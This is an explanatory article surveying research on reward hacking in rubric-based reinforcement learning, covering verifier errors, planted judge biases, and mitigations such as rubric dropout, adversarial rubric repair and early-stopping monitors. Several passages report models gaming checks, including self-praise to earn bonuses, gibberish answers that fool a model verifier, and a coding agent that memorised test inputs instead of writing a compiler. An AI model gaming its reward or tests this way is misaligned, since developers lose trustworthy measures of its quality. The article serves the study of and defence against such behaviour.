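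In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI advised developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, partly because models may have seen SWE-bench Verified's problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and experienced engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is faulty.

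Some tests enforced details not specified in the task, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1 per cent. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the faulty ones. A high score therefore does not show that the faults are harmless, because it can include passes on tests that an incomplete fix would also pass.

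Unlike faults in many soft criteria, these are ones a developer can repair once someone finds them, by loosening a test that is too strict or adding one for a missing case. But some of what maintainers want, such as code that is easy to read and change, is still hard to express as a test.

### Can a fixed list ever be enough?

Better lists reduce these losses, but Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that no fixed, finite list is adequate for every conceivable standard. They treat each criterion as a function *cᵢ* that gives an answer a number, and the true quality of the answer as another function, *R*. For any finite set of criteria, there is some *R* for which

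min E[(*R* − Σ *αᵢcᵢ* − *β*)²] = Var(*R*)

where the minimum covers every choice of the weights *α* and the constant *β* (unrelated to the *β* in the training formula). The left side is the average squared error of the best weighted sum of the criteria. The right side is the error from giving every answer the same average score. For that *R*, the rubric is therefore useless, however carefully someone chooses the weights.

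The proof constructs an *R* that is uncorrelated with each of the criteria. For example, suppose a rubric for replies to vague requests has two criteria, asking a question and giving a full answer. The user wants the model to do exactly one of these, and all four kinds of reply are equally common.

| Asks a clarifying question | Gives a full answer | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 |
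| no | yes | 1 |
| yes | yes | 0 |

Replies that ask a question have an average quality of 0.5, and so do replies that don't. The average is also 0.5 for replies that give a full answer and for replies that don't. Neither criterion alone helps predict quality, and no weighted sum of the two does better than scoring every reply 0.5.

The theorem covers only weighted sums. In the example, the rule "exactly one of the two" uses the same criteria and is right every time. A rubric author could add that rule as a third criterion, but the theorem implies that the longer list would still miss some other standard.

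Gupta and colleagues use the theorem to argue for writing new criteria for each request, as their own method does, but the theorem applies to that method too. The score on the first criterion that a model generates for a request is also a function of the request and the answer, and so is the score on each of the others. If the number of criteria is limited, there is always some standard that they cannot capture, even together. Evidence that new criteria work better therefore has to come from experiments, such as Gunjal and colleagues' finding that rubrics written for each prompt did better in training than four general criteria.

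In their survey, Chen and colleagues say the result shows that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex reward functions. But the proof does not rely on complexity, and the standard in the table is very simple. Gupta and colleagues present their theorem as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as proof that such criteria perform badly in practice.

The theorem also does not show that any human standard resembles the *R* in the proof, which was constructed to be unrelated to a given list. People write criteria to track what they value, so their criteria and values are usually related. Judges using the human rubrics in RubricBench were right in 85 per cent of the pairs, but would have been right in only about half if the rubrics were unrelated to what people value.

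## What happens when a model is trained against the check?

Most tests of a check use answers that weren't written to fool it. Training shifts the model's answers toward whatever the check rewards, so an unchanged check can be accurate before training and far less accurate afterwards.

Suppose a check passes 90 per cent of good answers, 30 per cent of ordinary bad ones, and every bad answer that falls in its blind spot, for instance by stating that it meets all the criteria. Before training, 40 per cent of the model's answers are good, 59.9 per cent are ordinary bad ones and 0.1 per cent fall in the blind spot. The check classifies about 78 per cent of these answers correctly, and a test on 200 of them would probably include none from the blind spot. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to total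 100 per cent.

| Rounds of training | Good (%) | Ordinary bad (%) | Blind spot (%) | Passed by the check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 59.9 | 0.1 | 54.1 |
| 20 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 90.2 |
| 60 | 41.8 | 0.0 | 58.2 | 95.8 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 98.9 | 99.9 |

At first the model improves, because good answers displace ordinary bad ones. Blind-spot answers have only a small advantage over good ones, but it compounds. After 100 rounds the check passes almost everything, and its verdicts are correct about 1 per cent of the time. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while what it was meant to measure fails to improve or gets worse. Real training is less regular than this, and a model that never writes a blind-spot answer cannot learn to write more of them.

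### Training with a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in real training at Scale AI. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, to assign rewards, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts with the same rubrics. The panel's grades were not used in training.

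On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier matched the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria, while the strong verifier matched it on 92 per cent in both subjects. The two verifiers were closer when measured against human experts on a different set of answers. The weak verifier had macro F1 scores of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong verifier had scores of 80.2 and 80.1.

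Those few points made a large difference in training. With the weak verifier, the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, even though the reward kept rising. With the strong verifier, the reward and the panel's score rose together. Scores on HealthBench, which neither run trained on, followed a similar pattern. The original model scored 0.214. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

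To track the verifier's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at newly credited criteria, those that the verifier passes now but failed 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 20 points and all three panel members reject criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40 per cent. With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. When models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical prompts with the weak verifier, the rate rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had for the smaller model.

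The starting rates are not evidence that the model had learned to exploit anything. The panel judged that the untrained model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria, so false accepts on 10 per cent of all criteria would already make up about a third of the verifier's passes. The rise is stronger evidence, but part of it may not come from exploitation. As a model runs out of real improvements, mistaken credits make up a larger share of new credits, even if their number stays the same. The fall on HealthBench is better evidence that the extra training did harm.

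The verifiers made three kinds of error, in similar proportions. Suppose, for example, that a criterion requires the answer to warn that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, and to advise asking a doctor first.

| Error | Share of errors (%) | An answer the verifier might wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0 | Warns of bleeding but never mentions a doctor |
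| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6 | Says only to "be careful" with the combination |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4 | Warns of an upset stomach instead of bleeding |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. GPT-5.4 described each of the 53,447 errors and a smaller model sorted them, so the exact shares depend on those models. In a third of the errors, the verifier had missed one requirement in a criterion that combined two or more. Splitting such criteria into single requirements should prevent many of these errors, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

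### Better scores, worse answers

The exploitation rate counts a verifier's mistakes, so it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric itself. To look for one, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers on 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them.

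Without using the rubrics, the panel rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The suggested cause is that the rubrics mostly reward inclusion. About 90 per cent of their weight goes to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6 per cent to criteria that require it to be accurate or to leave something out. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of accuracy and exclusion criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest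 rise, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer.

This evidence is correlational. When the model met more inclusion criteria on a given prompt, its answer also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect showed no such link, so the model may have made more errors simply by making more claims. Nobody retrained it with rebalanced rubrics, which would directly test the explanation.

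The judges without rubrics also had their own standard. They had to score conciseness and relevance separately, and rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This is sensible, but it penalises what the training rubrics reward. No doctor or patient compared the answers, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* tended to prefer longer answers. The 78.4 per cent is therefore clearer evidence of a conflict between two standards than of how readers would react. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, since a medical answer should be accurate at any length. The conflict was milder on HealthBench's questions, where the panel without rubrics preferred the original model in 57 per cent of the pairs with a clear winner, and overall quality fell by only 0.24.

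### Which weaknesses does a model find?

An ordinary LLM judge has many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds known biases to the scoring in its test environment, CHERRL. One judge scores each answer against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. The features are certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout.

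Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias twice, once on instruction-following prompts and once on medical prompts. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to earn the bonus while its score from the unaltered judge stalled or fell. In the other two runs, which rewarded blessings in instruction following and layout in medicine, it never learned to earn the bonus, probably because it rarely wrote answers with those features.

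The table gives the step at which hacking began in the other six runs. The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means good answers had the feature more often than bad ones.

| Training prompts | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
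| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each set of prompts, hacking began sooner when the feature was more closely tied to good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it, until it is common enough to earn bonuses by itself. Each set had only three features, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

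After that, shortcuts seemed to spread faster when the model could produce them more easily. Most of the features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. Layout spread more slowly, and it was also the feature Qwen3-4B produced least reliably on request, succeeding 66 per cent of the time compared with at least 95 per cent for the others.

The hacking damaged the skills the training was meant to improve. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7, and training without a planted bias raised this to 33.3. The three runs with hacking ended between 23.7 and 27.3. The damage could go unnoticed on a broader benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers to general requests, the model that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, about the same as the original's 10.3.

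CHERRL's biases are cruder than natural ones because each adds a fixed bonus for one feature, and the experiments mostly used one small model. But self-praise also appeared in He and colleagues' work on *AdvancedIF*, where no bias had been planted, so a model can discover at least one of these shortcuts on its own.

### Is a program harder to exploit?

A model cannot sway a program that compares two numbers by praising its own answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared programs with language models as verifiers for mathematics. More than 99 per cent of the answers the programs accepted were correct. But the programs rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average, for instance because an answer gave "3 hours" where the reference solution had "180 minutes". They rejected more correct answers on harder problems and from stronger models, whose answers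 take more varied forms.

When the program rejects a correct answer, the model loses a chance to learn from it. The researchers therefore tried a hybrid in which a language model rechecks only the answers that the program rejects. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.0 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the program alone, and 57.3 per cent when a small general-purpose model was added as the second verifier. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based verifier matters more when answers are harder to verify.

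Huang and colleagues then trained the second verifier to check answers. On a fixed set of answers that the program had not accepted, it recognised 62 per cent of the correct ones, up from 49 per cent, and a smaller share of the answers it passed were wrong. But it did worse in reinforcement learning than the original had. After about 450 steps, the reward surged and accuracy collapsed because the model had learned to answer with a single opening brace or a long run of gibberish. The program correctly rejected these answers, but the second verifier then passed them.

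The untrained verifier had the same weakness. In a separate test, empty symbols such as a lone brace fooled it 24 per cent of the time, yet the model trained with it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect the model was too weak to find the trick. If so, the fact that one model didn't exploit a verifier during training does not show that the verifier is safe for a stronger model. Another verifier, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. The same kind of trick fooled it 0.2 per cent of the time, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's reference verdicts throughout training.

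Programs offer much less protection when there is no known solution to compare against and the rule measures the criterion poorly. For example, a model rewarded for a low Flesch–Kincaid grade could write short fragments that explain nothing.

Unit tests fall between these cases, because they run the code but cover only some of what it should do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a data format parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that mostly covered one feature at a time, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

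The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Gaps tended to be larger on bigger programs, and further attempts did not reliably close them. One agent was told to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, and instead produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the test inputs.

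Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent can make honest mistakes when combining features, and weaker models, which presumably make more of them, had larger gaps. The memorised tests are a clear case of reward hacking, though. SpecBench also shows that the problem does not require training, since the agents' weights stayed fixed while they revised their code until the visible tests passed.

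### Stronger verifiers and changing rubrics

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the strong verifier reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but the trained models still rated below the original. A strong verifier can also be expensive to run on every answer. Training the verifier on experts' verdicts, as He and colleagues did, or using hidden reference answers, as in RLR³, can also reduce verifier errors, but neither method can supply a criterion that the rubric lacks.

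One way to supply missing criteria is to update the rubric during training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, pair answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version. Another language model looks for differences that the rubric ignores and turns them into new criteria before the next update. Their justification is a bound on the error in the direction of the update:

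error ≤ *C* × total weight of the missing criteria

Here *C* depends on the model being trained. Adding a true criterion lowers the bound if quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the grader applies them correctly.

In Rezaei and colleagues' example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards only the fact that limewater turns milky. Two answers include this fact, but one adds an unnecessary detail about solubility and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. They present the claim about specificity as something the rubric should reward. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the new criterion would reward an error. Comparing two answers can show how they differ, but someone still has to know which difference is an improvement.

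The method improved results by up to 8 per cent over fixed rubrics on general benchmarks and on the paper's own test sets, whose rubrics did not include the new criteria. This suggests the added criteria were useful overall, but a higher final score does not show how much reward hacking they prevented.

*DR Tulu* also updates its rubrics and adds negative criteria when the model starts to misbehave. For example, a model rewarded for accurate citations might copy passages word for word from its sources, and a new criterion can penalise this. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from updating the rubrics.

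A new criterion has to be added while some answers still avoid the fault it penalizes. *DR Tulu* discards any added criterion that gives every answer in a group the same score, because identical scores give GRPO no training signal. If all the answers copy from their sources, it discards the criterion against copying.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method. It leaves the rubric unchanged but randomly ignores some of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns its reward only some of the time.

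Suppose one answer is ahead of its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another is ahead by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The lead that rests on one criterion is a noisier signal, which should slow the learning of narrow tricks more than the learning of general improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this only as intuition.

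They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions from other datasets. The table gives these scores for the largest model, Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score (%) | Average over steps 400–600 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
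| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the score with dropout fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a higher score on both tests than the dropout run averaged late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who cannot tell when the score has peaked.

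Near-duplicate criteria make independent dropout less effective. If three criteria ask for the same thing, dropping each independently at 50 per cent removes all three only 12.5 per cent of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes them together half the time, and this version did better on both tests at every model size. The opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differ, averaged 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 28.2 for the unmodified rubric. Yang and colleagues suspect that it concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to game. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

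### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for loopholes in advance. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests generated rubrics on tasks that have no legitimate solution, so an honest answer has to admit that there is none. Each task comes with a list of claims an answer may and may not make. On 45 cases selected for difficulty, attackers exploited at least 36 per cent of the rubrics from each generator tested, but none of the rubrics that followed the lists of claims.

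The exact rates are unreliable because they depend on the set-up used to decide whether an attack succeeded. For one generator, three set-ups gave exploitation rates of 33.3, 75.6 and 66.7 per cent with the same rubrics, attacks and judge's scores.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses deliberately flawed answers to repair rubrics. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, and a separate judge confirms the flaw. Another model then revises the rubric until the flawed answer loses marks. In one example, the rubric only requires the answer to name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places France in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric checks for that error.

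After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, averaged over nine test sets. Rubrics written directly from the request did so 70.1 per cent of the time, and the best competing method, from *Chasing the Tail*, reached 74.0 per cent. When the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7 per cent. Writing concrete bad answers seems to improve rubrics much more than asking a model to criticise its own.

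Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. Some comparisons adjust for length or formatting, so longer answers do not explain the whole gain. This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the experiments did not track the reward alongside an independent quality score during training. The attacker also tries only a few answers per prompt, whereas reinforcement learning may try thousands and reinforce whatever scores well.

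### Knowing when to stop

If quality rises before it falls, a developer can keep the version from the peak. The developer can't find the peak from the training reward, which in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak verifier was highest at or near the end. Regular grading by a stronger judge can find it but costs money. Wang and colleagues instead built an agent that searches the training logs for suspicious changes. In the six CHERRL runs with hacking, its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that checked each step separately missed the hacking in three of those runs.

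Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge at all, the self-internalization gap. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and calculate how probable those answers are under the same model with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If the averages are −1.3 and −0.9, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards 0 as the model's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric. The measure works because the rubric-guided answers were good even before training, when the panel gave them 0.75 in medicine, compared with 0.25 for ordinary answers.

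Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, across three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of panel score out of 100. Stopping at the highest training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points, so using the gap helped modestly.

The gap measures how closely a model follows its rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept improving to the end and gave no reason to stop training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.
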